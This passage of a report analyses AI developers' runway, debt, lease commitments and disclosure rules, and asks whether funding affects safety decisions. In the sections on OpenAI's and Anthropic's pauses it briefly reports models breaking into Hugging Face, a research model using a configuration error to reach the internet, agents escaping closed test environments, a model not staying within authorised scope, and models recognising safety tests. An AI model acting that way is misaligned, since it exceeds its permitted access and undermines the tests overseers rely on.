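Anthropic itself had borrowed only $6.2 billion, in convertible notes issued to Amazon, which looks small beside its cash. Other companies do much of the borrowing for its computing capacity. A separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. One such deal, Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and a second, announced on the day Anthropic published its prospectus, will provide $63 billion. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that leases that had not yet started grew from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026.

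Broadcom, which supplies the chips, gives the lenders in the $63 billion deal some protection. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), if Anthropic fails to meet its lease obligations and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion, leaving $2.75 billion uncovered. This makes the deal easier to finance, but Anthropic still has to make its payments. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA warned that these specialised chips are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

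Broadcom may also lend Anthropic money to pay for the leases. Anthropic can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, about a third of the cost of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of computing capacity. The normal interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses the revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of their market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic another $1.7 billion a year, at a time when weak revenue had increased its need for the money.

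The Broadcom loan might not be available in a serious crisis. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports Anthropic's warning that some defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately while limiting its use of the loan to pay it. Anthropic also placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April and may have to add more, which leaves less for other expenses such as salaries.

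Google could provide another $20 billion and Amazon another $15 billion, bringing possible supplier financing to $77 billion. Whether that money belongs in the runway calculation depends on when Anthropic needs it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Capefearadvisors, cites Amazon's quarterly report to show that an Amazon credit facility becomes available only as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. It would therefore expire in May 2029, eight months before the money runs out in the table's last row. The facility could still help if Anthropic borrowed earlier, but the calculation would then have to include repayments.

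Anthropic has a more dependable source of money in a five-year, $15 billion credit line from a group of banks. It reported $146.6 billion of liquidity on 30 September, including bank credit lines. That figure is reasonable for the next year because Anthropic can draw on the line for general needs. Adding the whole $77 billion from suppliers would be much harder to justify.

Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing capacity, resell Claude and compete with it. They may be willing to help Anthropic in a difficult year, because they would lose an investment and a customer if it collapsed. But a general fall in demand for AI could hurt their own finances at the same time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

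### What Anthropic told investors about its liquidity

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and revenue rapidly "to generate the cash flows necessary to satisfy" its commitments, as Kahn quotes it. It also warned, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds that the company may have to seek more financing "sooner than expected".

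These statements are more useful than a generic warning that the company may need more money. Investors learn that Anthropic is relying on growth to pay for contracts it has already signed and expects that growth to slow, but not how much growth would be enough or how long Anthropic could manage without it. "Rapidly" could mean that Anthropic needs to double its revenue by late 2027 or increase it fivefold. "Sooner than expected" doesn't indicate when Anthropic had expected to raise money.

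The figures are more informative than the wording around them. Anthropic included a table of contractual obligations, though the SEC no longer requires one, and outsiders could not have made the estimates above without its first-year figure. The table was blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public prospectus of 26 October, according to National Law Review. Anthropic did not fill it in until 2 November, 17 days before trading began.

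Even then, the total left out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of payments under arrangements without fixed dollar commitments, which Anthropic disclosed separately. Including them would bring the November total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.07 trillion. Leaving them out is defensible if Anthropic can still withdraw from the arrangements, but readers who want to know how much the company plans to spend need both figures.

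Press totals were even harder to compare. Reuters reported at least $518 billion in September, The New York Times added up $807 billion of contracts in October, and Anthropic gave $895.4 billion a week later. Some of the increase came from new contracts and some from differences in what each total included, so an investor could easily have mistaken a change in counting for a sudden increase in spending.

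Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, summed up Anthropic's position as "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations". That seems fair. Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money in the next year, but whether it can pay for later years depends mainly on growth that hasn't happened yet.

### OpenAI's leaked figures

OpenAI has not published accounts, and private companies generally don't have to. Figures for the first half of 2025, which reached the press that October, showed revenue of about $4.3 billion, net burn of $2.5 billion, and about $17.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. The net loss was $13.5 billion. More than half of it came from revaluing investors' rights to convert their interests into shares, the same kind of charge that later dominated Anthropic's accounts.

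Dividing OpenAI's cash by its average burn for those six months gives a runway of 42 months. But later reports put its burn for the whole of 2025 at about $8 billion, so it burned roughly $5.5 billion in the second half. At that rate, the same cash would have lasted 19 months, nearly two years less than the first calculation suggested. The company raised more money before this became a problem.

OpenAI's forecasts changed quickly too. In September 2025, the press reported that it expected to burn about $17 billion in 2026. By February 2026, the reported figure was about $25 billion. At that rate, the $20 billion it was still trying to raise in December would last less than ten months, and the $30 billion it had originally wanted would last a little over fourteen. OpenAI's total runway was longer than the new money alone would provide, because it also had money from earlier rounds, and its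 revenue may have grown faster than the February forecast assumed.

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that dependent on conditions to be met later. Press reports named a stock market listing as one way to meet them. If those terms still apply, postponing the listing to 2027 could also delay a large payment. Investors in the current round can ask OpenAI about this, but readers relying on leaked figures have to guess.

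Outsiders often can't tell from a leak whether "burn" includes the cost of buying chips, whether an auditor has checked the figures, or which pages the source withheld. A leaked forecast may also have been written to persuade investors, who are more likely to invest if they expect losses to end soon. Anthropic's figures come with definitions, notes and legal liability, so they deserve more trust than OpenAI's even when both are equally precise.

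### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI doesn't have a runway of its own in the usual sense, because SpaceX can pay its bills with money from rockets, satellites or new investors. American accounting rules make a company report profits and losses for its main segments separately, but they don't require a cash balance for each one. An investor may therefore learn that the AI business is losing money without being able to say when it would run out. The relevant question is how long SpaceX could and would support it.

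Besides raising money from its listing, SpaceX sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds in June, though their price initially fell so sharply that it surprised lenders. It has also agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The lease lets SpaceX add computing capacity without paying for the equipment upfront, but it adds to future bills.

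SpaceX's AI business also depends on Anthropic's money. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June. Later contracts raised this to $3.1 billion a month. Once Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice, its own position is safer, but SpaceX can count on only about three months of payments, or $9.3 billion. If Anthropic's revenue fell, xAI could lose a large source of income when its own customers might also be spending less.

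### What Hong Kong requires

Hong Kong's exchange required Zhipu and MiniMax, which are far smaller than the American developers, to say more directly whether they had enough money. Any company listing there must state in its prospectus that it has enough working capital for at least the next twelve months. Its sponsor, the bank that brings it to market, must confirm to the exchange that the company made this statement after careful enquiry. American going-concern rules require managers to disclose a problem only if they find one.

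Both developers listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which covers specialist technology companies. Companies with less than HK$250 million (about $32 million) in annual revenue count as pre-commercial under the chapter and must meet stricter requirements. MiniMax was just below that threshold in 2024, with revenue of about $30.5 million, while Zhipu was above it.

A pre-commercial company must have enough working capital, including the proceeds of its listing, to cover at least 125% of its costs for the next twelve months. If costs stay constant, that is enough for 15 months. The calculation covers research, operating and administrative costs but generally leaves out capital spending, except for interest and repayments on money borrowed to pay for it. An AI developer that buys $500 million of chips with its own cash can therefore leave the purchase out of its costs, while a competitor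 that rents the same computing power has to include the rent.

Prospectuses for unprofitable companies in Hong Kong also commonly include a burn rate and an estimate of how long the cash will last, with and without the listing proceeds. The burn rate usually combines cash used in operations, capital spending and lease payments, so it includes some of what the 125% test leaves out. MiniMax reported a cash balance of about $1.05 billion at the end of September 2025 and a burn rate of about $28 million a month, which gave it a little over three years without the listing proceeds. It also reported a net loss of $512 million for the first nine months of 2025, but much of that loss, as at Anthropic, came from revaluing instruments that convert into shares. Treating the whole loss as burn would give a runway of only about 18 months.

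Zhipu had a shorter runway, with about 2.55 billion yuan in cash in the middle of 2025 and an adjusted loss of about 1.75 billion yuan over the previous six months. Using that loss as a rough substitute for cash burn gives a runway of just under nine months. Its listing raised HK$4.35 billion before costs, or about 3.9 billion yuan, enough for another 13 months at the same rate. When a company states that it has enough working capital, it can count such proceeds and its bank facilities, so the statement doesn't mean that it could have lasted a year without them.

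These estimates can go out of date soon after a company lists. Chapter 18C doesn't require a new burn-rate estimate every month, and Hong Kong companies normally publish full results only twice a year. But the law requires them to announce inside information as soon as reasonably practicable, and that can include a sharp deterioration in their finances. A developer whose cash was running out much faster than expected might therefore have to tell investors between reports.

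Hong Kong's approach would have helped Anthropic's investors less than it helped MiniMax's. A burn rate based on past spending would have been close to zero, just before Anthropic's computing payments were due to rise steeply. The working-capital statement covers only the next twelve months, and Anthropic's cash before the listing was almost twice its commitments for that period. Anthropic could therefore have given the required assurance without addressing 2028, when its commitments would average about $116 billion a year.

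## Does a developer's funding affect its safety decisions?

A developer with little money may be more tempted to cut a safety test short, because it must keep paying its bills while it waits. But it may also be less able to survive an accident, which would give it a reason to take more care. Studies of airlines, factories and mines give some support to both arguments. AI developers have made too few such decisions in public to show which effect is stronger for them.

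### Why money could matter either way

With only $4 billion left, the hypothetical developer could last eight months if it released its new model now, but four months of extra testing would use up all its money. Its managers might believe the testing is worth far more than the $2 billion in lost revenue and still be unable to afford it without a loan.

Shareholders also can't lose more than their company is worth. Suppose the testing would cut the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage from 5% to 2%. If the company is worth $200 billion and would have to pay for the damage, the testing saves its shareholders an average of $3 billion, which is more than it costs. If the company's value has fallen to $40 billion, the testing saves them only $1.2 billion, which is less than it costs. The accident would still do $100 billion of damage, but other people would bear $60 billion of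 it.

The first half of that example also supports the opposite argument. A company with a lot to lose should pay for the testing even if its managers care only about money. Success can also make caution more expensive. If customers would pay $1 billion a month for the new model instead of $0.5 billion, the four months of testing would cost the company $4 billion in sales, even though its finances are healthier.

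### Airlines

Airlines have published both their profits and their accidents for decades. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (roughly, profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). She used each airline's margin from the previous year so that the cost of an accident couldn't distort it, and adjusted for factors such as flight length, experience and flying in Alaska. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

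This estimate fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But the estimated link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines had managers who were better at both making money and avoiding accidents.

The link seemed strongest for smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect for the six largest, including American, Delta and United, though she couldn't rule out from her accident data that the effect was the same for airlines of all sizes. She suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that regulators might leave them less room to cut back on safety.

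Peter Madsen later found a different pattern in data on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU, the university where he worked. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% by which an airline missed or beat its target. Madsen attributes this to people taking risks, often without realising it, when a goal is within reach. If he is right, a developer that has nearly met the revenue forecast it gave investors might be more tempted to rush a release than one that is far behind.

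There is also evidence that a financially weak company can react more strongly to danger. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes how airlines changed their fleets after accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, the less profitable ones increased aircraft sales by 55%, compared with 29% for the more profitable ones. The researchers think managers of struggling airlines saw safety as a matter of survival. But these airlines were responding to an accident that had already happened, and the article also notes that safety records tend to get worse when profits are low.

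### Factories and mines

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at workplaces belonging to 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher relative to the average. They found no link between a company's cash balance and injuries when they compared each workplace with itself over time, which weakens the case for predicting safety from runway alone.

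Debt might only appear to cause injuries, since companies with heavy machinery may both borrow more and hurt more people. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore used three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies with debts about to fall due had trouble replacing them.
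- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

In all three cases, injuries fell when companies had more cash or rose when they had less. The results imply that a typical change in cash flow (one standard deviation) changes injuries by 8.4% to 11.9% of the average. Each test had weaknesses. For example, the oil test had only 19 exposed companies, and the companies hit by the credit crisis differed from the comparison group in other ways. But a single hidden cause could not easily produce the same pattern in all three tests.

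Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value was 6.1% lower after a typical increase in its injury rate, although they were cautious about the cause. Poor safety therefore seems to reduce a company's value, which is a premise of the opposite argument, but companies short of money still had more injuries.

Lenders may add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* found that workplace safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs. An AI developer could face similar pressure if it failed to meet the revenue conditions attached to its borrowing, such as those in Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom.

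A rich company can skimp on safety too. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators partly blamed a cost-cutting decision not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the world's most profitable companies at the time, so the pressure to cut costs came from its budgets rather than a lack of cash.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) qualifies these results. It uses changes in the world prices of 16 metals to study safety at American mines. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per worker rose by about 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. The higher price gave the mine more money for safety, but the mine also lost more in sales when it paused work for training or slowed production.

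They then looked at price rises that benefited only another mine with the same owner. These gave the owner more cash to share between the mines without making the first mine's output more valuable, and injuries at the first mine fell. Extra money on its own therefore seems to improve safety, but extra demand can harm safety more than the money helps it. So a successful funding round and a surge in customers could have opposite effects on an AI developer's safety, even though both lengthen its runway.

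Companies also take more care when they expect accidents to cost more. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues found that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% and productivity fell by 11%. A serious AI accident might similarly make other developers more careful, regardless of their finances.

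### How far does an AI developer resemble an airline?

Airlines and AI developers both pay for precautions that are meant to prevent accidents but that customers can't easily see. But American airlines must meet federal safety standards however little money they have, while AI developers still set most of their own standards, so money can influence AI developers' decisions more. In this respect they are probably closer to the smaller airlines in Rose's study, although OpenAI and Anthropic can raise money at least as easily as the largest airlines.

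The harms also differ. Rose's data included more than one accident per airline per year, and most of the injuries in Cohn and Wardlaw's data were not fatal, so we can't learn much from either study about how companies treat a rare catastrophe whose victims are mostly strangers. A developer also has more to fear from competitors during a delay. An airline that grounds an aircraft for repairs loses some fares, but a developer that pauses for several months may permanently lose its technical lead. Competition could therefore affect its safety decisions even if it had unlimited cash.

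### OpenAI's pauses and postponements

NDTV reports that OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 because its models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that the pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI had good reason to stop.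 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then fixed the flaws its agents had found. Neither report gives the cost of the pause.

OpenAI expects its revenue to grow by $70 billion between 2026 and 2027. If the pause delayed all that growth by 11 days, the company would lose roughly $2 billion of revenue in 2027 ($70 billion × 11/365). The true figure is probably lower, because engineers can make up for lost time. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026), and $2 billion is less than 2% of that. OpenAI could afford to stop for 11 days, so the pause doesn't show what the company would do if it were short of money.

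Abandoning a release may cost more than a short pause in training. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The lost revenue would be what GPT-6.1 would have earned minus what customers continued to pay for GPT-6. Outsiders can't calculate that without OpenAI's forecasts.

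OpenAI also gave safety as a reason for postponing its stock market listing, though it was probably not the only reason. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the company had "a lot of stuff to do" on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. In June, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was already considering a delay until 2027, according to a New York Times report cited in Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026). Markets were volatile at the time, and SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply. OpenAI also said that month that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

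In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, but she left open an earlier date. Financial Express reports that she said the money raised in March "gives us flexibility". She was talking about when to list, not when to release a model, though her remark fits the idea that a well-funded company can wait.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

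Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and described the change as a way to avoid slowing development. This resembles the refusal to slow down alone that thezvi found in the prospectus.

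The condition concerns competition, but a lead protects a developer in much the same way as money does. If Anthropic were six months ahead of its competitors, it could pause for six weeks and still release its model first. If it were only two weeks ahead, it could lose customers during the same pause. The policy makes a pause least likely when it would hurt Anthropic most, and according to the funding argument, the same is true of a company short of money. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether Anthropic had followed the policy, since they can't measure its lead over models that competitors haven't released.

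Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its work that summer, after its models' break-ins, without waiting for its competitors. It gave security as the reason for both this pause and a separate delay in training a new model. Press accounts of its prospectus don't report a cost for either decision.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares that year, so it had reason to worry about delays, but also to avoid another break-in before the sale. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its decision to pause is compatible with both arguments.

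### What would test the claim?

These cases show that well-funded developers sometimes accept short delays after something goes wrong. They can't show whether running short of money makes a developer less careful, because neither company was close to that point. The public is more likely to hear about a pause than about a decision not to pause. For example, if a developer cut a test from eight weeks to three because it needed the revenue, outsiders might know only that the model was released on time.

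To test the claim, an outsider would need to know each developer's planned and actual testing time for each model, including models released on schedule. The developer would also have to disclose its cash, available credit and payments due over the following year, as of the time of the decision. An estimate of the revenue at stake would help to separate the effects of having little money from those of strong demand, as in the study of mines. For pauses, it would be useful to know the dates, the cost of idle computing capacity and the revenue delayed.

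Even with all these figures, an answer could take years. Six developers reporting every quarter for five years would provide 120 observations. Rose had 726 yearly observations of airlines, and her main estimate was still uncertain. Testing times would be easier to study than accidents, because every release provides a testing time.

Anthropic's listing offers an early opportunity to study whether funding affects safety decisions, because it brought the company more than $90 billion at once. If Anthropic had published its planned and actual testing times for the year before the listing and continued to do so afterwards, outsiders could see whether it tested for longer once it had more money. They would have to allow for the pressure to meet shareholders' expectations, which began on the same day.

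## What must a private developer disclose?

OpenAI paused some of its training at least twice in 2026, but as a private company it didn't have to publish the cash balance or payment schedule that would show how easily it could afford the pauses. American law generally lets a company keep its accounts private until it offers shares to the public or has many shareholders. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply to both listed and private developers, so OpenAI may have to publish more about catastrophic risk than about its finances.

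The table lists the main American duties roughly in the order in which a growing company meets them.

| Duty | When it applies | Who receives the information | Does the public see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form D | Within 15 days of the first sale in a private offering under Regulation D | The SEC | Yes, but it contains no accounts |
| Rule 701(e) | When share awards to staff exceed $10 million in 12 months | The people who receive the awards | No |
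| Section 12(g) | When a company has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders on record or 500 who aren't "accredited" (wealthy or expert) | The SEC and investors | Yes, in full |
| Delaware's benefit statement | At least every two years, for public benefit corporations | Shareholders | Only if the company's charter or bylaws require it, or the company chooses to publish it |

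### Selling shares privately

A company that sells shares in the United States must normally register the sale with the SEC and publish a prospectus. Regulation D exempts private sales. Under Rule 506, its most widely used part, a company can raise any amount if it sells almost entirely to accredited investors. These include large institutions and people with more than $1 million, not counting their home. The company doesn't have to give accredited investors any particular document, so they get what they can negotiate, which might be monthly cash forecasts for a fund investing $5 billion or only a slide presentation for one investing $5 million.

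The company must then file a Form D within 15 days after the first investor is irrevocably committed, according to the SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024). Anyone can read the form online, but it mainly identifies the company's leaders and gives the size of the offering. Companies report their revenue only as a range, and they can decline to disclose it. The highest range is "over $100 million", so Anthropic, which reported an annual revenue pace of $47 billion in May 2026, could have selected the same range as a company with revenue of just over $100 million.

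Some companies avoid filing Form D by relying directly on the Securities Act's exemption for private sales, which doesn't require the form. Anthropic may have done this. It announced two funding rounds totaling $95 billion in February and May 2026, but capefearadvisors searched the SEC's database for filings from 1 January to 17 July that named Anthropic and found that Anthropic had submitted none of them.

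More people may soon be able to buy shares on these terms. On 30 September 2026, the SEC asked for comments on treating accountants, financial planners and some other professionals as accredited investors. National Law Review's *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor* (2026) reports that any adult could also qualify by passing a new exam of about 75 multiple-choice questions. The exam would test whether people understand investing, but passing it wouldn't entitle them to see a developer's accounts. Lynn's *Back to School Edition* (2026) lists further plans on the SEC's agenda to expand private offerings and give ordinary investors more access to them.

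### Telling employees

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares or options, and Rule 701 lets private companies do this without registering the shares. If the awards exceed $10 million in any 12 months, the company must give the recipients a summary of the plan, information about the risks of the investment, and financial statements no more than 180 days old. eCFR's *Exemption for offers and sales of securities*, the government's online copy of the rule, shows that options count at their exercise price. A frontier developer is likely to pass the $10 million threshold early. For example, if it grants 500 employees options on 10,000 shares each at $5 a share, the total is $25 million.

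An employee with options may still wait years after the grant for the accounts, because the company only has to deliver them a reasonable period before the employee exercises the options. SEC staff issued new guidance in March 2026 on when the documents are due, according to *Corp Fin Issues New & Updated CDIs on Rule 701* (2026), but the $10 million limit still applied in August.

A safety researcher at a private developer could therefore see both its test results and its accounts, which few outsiders can do. But companies usually make employees keep such documents confidential. Rule 701 also doesn't specify which risks a company must disclose, so a developer could warn that its shares might become worthless without mentioning an inconclusive safety test.

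Google broke this rule between 2002 and 2004, while still private, by granting employees more than $80 million of options without giving them the required financial statements. The SEC found that Google withheld them because it worried the information would reach competitors. Google settled the case in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing.

### Counting shareholders

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act can require a company to report publicly even if it never sells shares to the public. Cooley GO's *What is the 500 stockholder rule* explains that this happens when the company is over both the asset limit and one of the shareholder limits at the end of its financial year. The company then has 120 days to register its shares, as the SEC set out when it updated its rules. After that, it must file annual and quarterly reports much like a listed company's, including risk factors and management's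 discussion of the company's finances.

This rule used to apply to more companies. Before 2012, the limit was 500 shareholders of any kind, and Google's founders told investors in 2004 that the resulting deadline had sped up their decision to go public. Congress has since raised the limit and excluded employees who received their shares as pay from the count. An investment vehicle also generally counts as one shareholder, however many people have invested in it, unless the company uses the vehicle mainly to evade the rule.

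Suppose a developer has 900 accredited investors, 5,000 employees with shares they received as pay, and ten investment vehicles with 300 investors each. In total, 8,900 people have money or pay at stake, but the company has only 910 shareholders under the rule. It could more than double that number before it had to report.

Before Anthropic listed, the fund Destiny Tech100 held an interest in it through one such vehicle. Capefearadvisors found that the fund valued this interest at about $134 million, or 18% of its assets. The public could buy shares in the fund and so invest indirectly in Anthropic, which did not have to disclose anything to them.

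### Reporting on a public benefit

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. At least every two years, such a company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the statement to include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

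This is the closest that general American company law comes to requiring a private developer to report on safety. A board could set an objective of measuring how often its models recognise tests, then publish the result and say whether it was satisfied. But it could also measure success by the number of safety papers its staff had written, since Delaware doesn't require an outside standard or certificate. OpenAI took its present form in October 2025, so its first statement may not be due until October 2027. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in Nevada in 2024.

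Shareholders who think directors have failed to balance profit with the public benefit can sue, but in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 2% would have been worth $19.3 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, an investor would need about 24,100 shares. The case would still be hard to win, because Delaware protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

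### Lying to private investors

A company that is exempt from registering its shares still may not deceive the people who buy them. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping-app company, of deceiving investors who had put in more than $40 million. He allegedly told them that AI completed customers' purchases when workers were completing them by hand.

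A private developer that told investors its model had "passed every safety test", without adding that the model had recognised most of them as tests, could face a similar claim over a half-truth. If it said nothing about the tests, investors would usually have no claim under Rule 10b-5, and they couldn't use Section 11 either, because there would be no registration statement. Large investors can get some protection by having the company guarantee certain facts in the contract. Someone harmed by the model who had never bought shares couldn't sue under either provision.

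### The confidential draft

A company that wants to list its shares can send SEC staff a draft prospectus without publishing it. In 2012 Congress gave this right to companies with modest revenue, and in 2017 SEC staff extended similar treatment to larger ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too large for the 2012 law, so they depend on the staff's policy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the law's guarantee of confidentiality doesn't cover drafts submitted under the policy. It advises companies using the policy to request confidential treatment from the SEC separately.

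A draft registration statement must be substantially complete, but the company can leave out financial information that it reasonably believes it won't need when it files publicly, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025). For example, a company that submitted a draft in June 2026 might expect to file publicly only after its 2026 accounts were ready. It could leave its 2023 results out of the draft, because the public filing would cover 2024 to 2026.

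The staff's policy sets no date by which a company must list or withdraw. A company that goes ahead must publish its registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which managers and banks promote the shares to investors. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, a company with no road show must publish them at least 15 days before the date from which it wants the SEC to allow the sale. Anthropic published its documents on 26 October, so its road show could start on 10 November at the earliest.

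The SEC releases its letters to the company later, at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements*. For Anthropic, that probably means the second half of December 2026. But if a company abandons its listing, its drafts and its correspondence with the SEC can stay private, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*.

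OpenAI's draft has now been confidential for six months. When the company announced it on 8 June, it had not decided when to list and said "it may be a while" (quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). Three weeks later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. The news hurt SoftBank, a listed company with a large stake in OpenAI, so some public investors were already exposed to a business whose accounts they couldn't read.

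In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that most of the company's revenue now came from businesses. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027, he replied, "I think so", according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026). Brockman could say "most" of the revenue without giving a percentage, but in a prospectus OpenAI would have to support that claim with audited accounts.

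The first draft might eventually reveal something about safety as well as money, because OpenAI submitted it before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI lists its shares, outsiders will be able to compare that draft with later ones and see what the company changed in its warnings after the break-in, but the drafts may never become public if it decides against listing.

### Piecing together a private company's finances

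Before Anthropic listed, outsiders had to estimate its finances partly from other companies' filings. Capefearadvisors counted 999 SEC filings from 1 January to 17 July that named Anthropic. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings, so there was less to learn from them than the number suggests. Filings from suppliers and large investors were more useful.

A supplier has to describe what matters to its own shareholders, so outsiders may learn more about a developer's contract with a small supplier than about a bigger one with Google. TeraWulf, a small data-centre company, disclosed that Anthropic had leased about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky for 20 years. Google reported its much larger deal with Anthropic only as part of a total of hundreds of billions of dollars in orders from all its cloud customers. But suppliers' filings don't always name the developer. CoreWeave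 announced a computing deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but didn't mention Anthropic in its SEC filings. Broadcom disclosed in a filing that it had guaranteed $29 billion of debt for "a customer", and identified the customer as Anthropic in a separate announcement.

Investors' filings provided evidence about Anthropic's value. Amazon raised the value of its private holdings by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of Anthropic, and added another $50.5 billion for Anthropic in the second quarter. Based on gains like these and OpenAI's leaked accounts, capefearadvisors expected Anthropic to report a charge for the rising value of its convertible instruments, which the prospectus later confirmed.

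Court records can supply exact amounts and dates. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, a copyright case brought by authors. AllMind found in the court file that Anthropic had paid a $450 million instalment in August 2026 and owed another by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a "qualifying funding event" if that came first. Anthropic's listing may have brought that payment forward to December 2026, depending on how the settlement defines such an event. Court records like these are available only when somebody sues, and they cover only what the case is about.

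Leaks can also reveal a private developer's finances. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. They showed that about half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, and they gave outsiders a clearer view of where the money went than any supplier's filing had. But outsiders had to wait for someone to leak the accounts, and they have no assurance that anyone will leak next year's.

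Anthropic's prospectus offers a rare chance to check an estimate compiled from public disclosures. On 6 September, AllMind added up the computing commitments it found in filings and company announcements, excluding press reports. It got more than $180 billion, or about $225 billion with the SpaceX contract. That was less than half of the $518 billion reported from Anthropic's confidential draft the same month, and about a quarter of the total Anthropic published in November.

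The missing information mattered even more for estimating runway. AllMind could find no published figure for Anthropic's cash, profit or profit margin, and the latest revenue figure was four months old. An outsider therefore had a partial list of Anthropic's future bills but not its cash or net burn, the two numbers needed for a basic runway calculation.

### Private accounts in Britain and France

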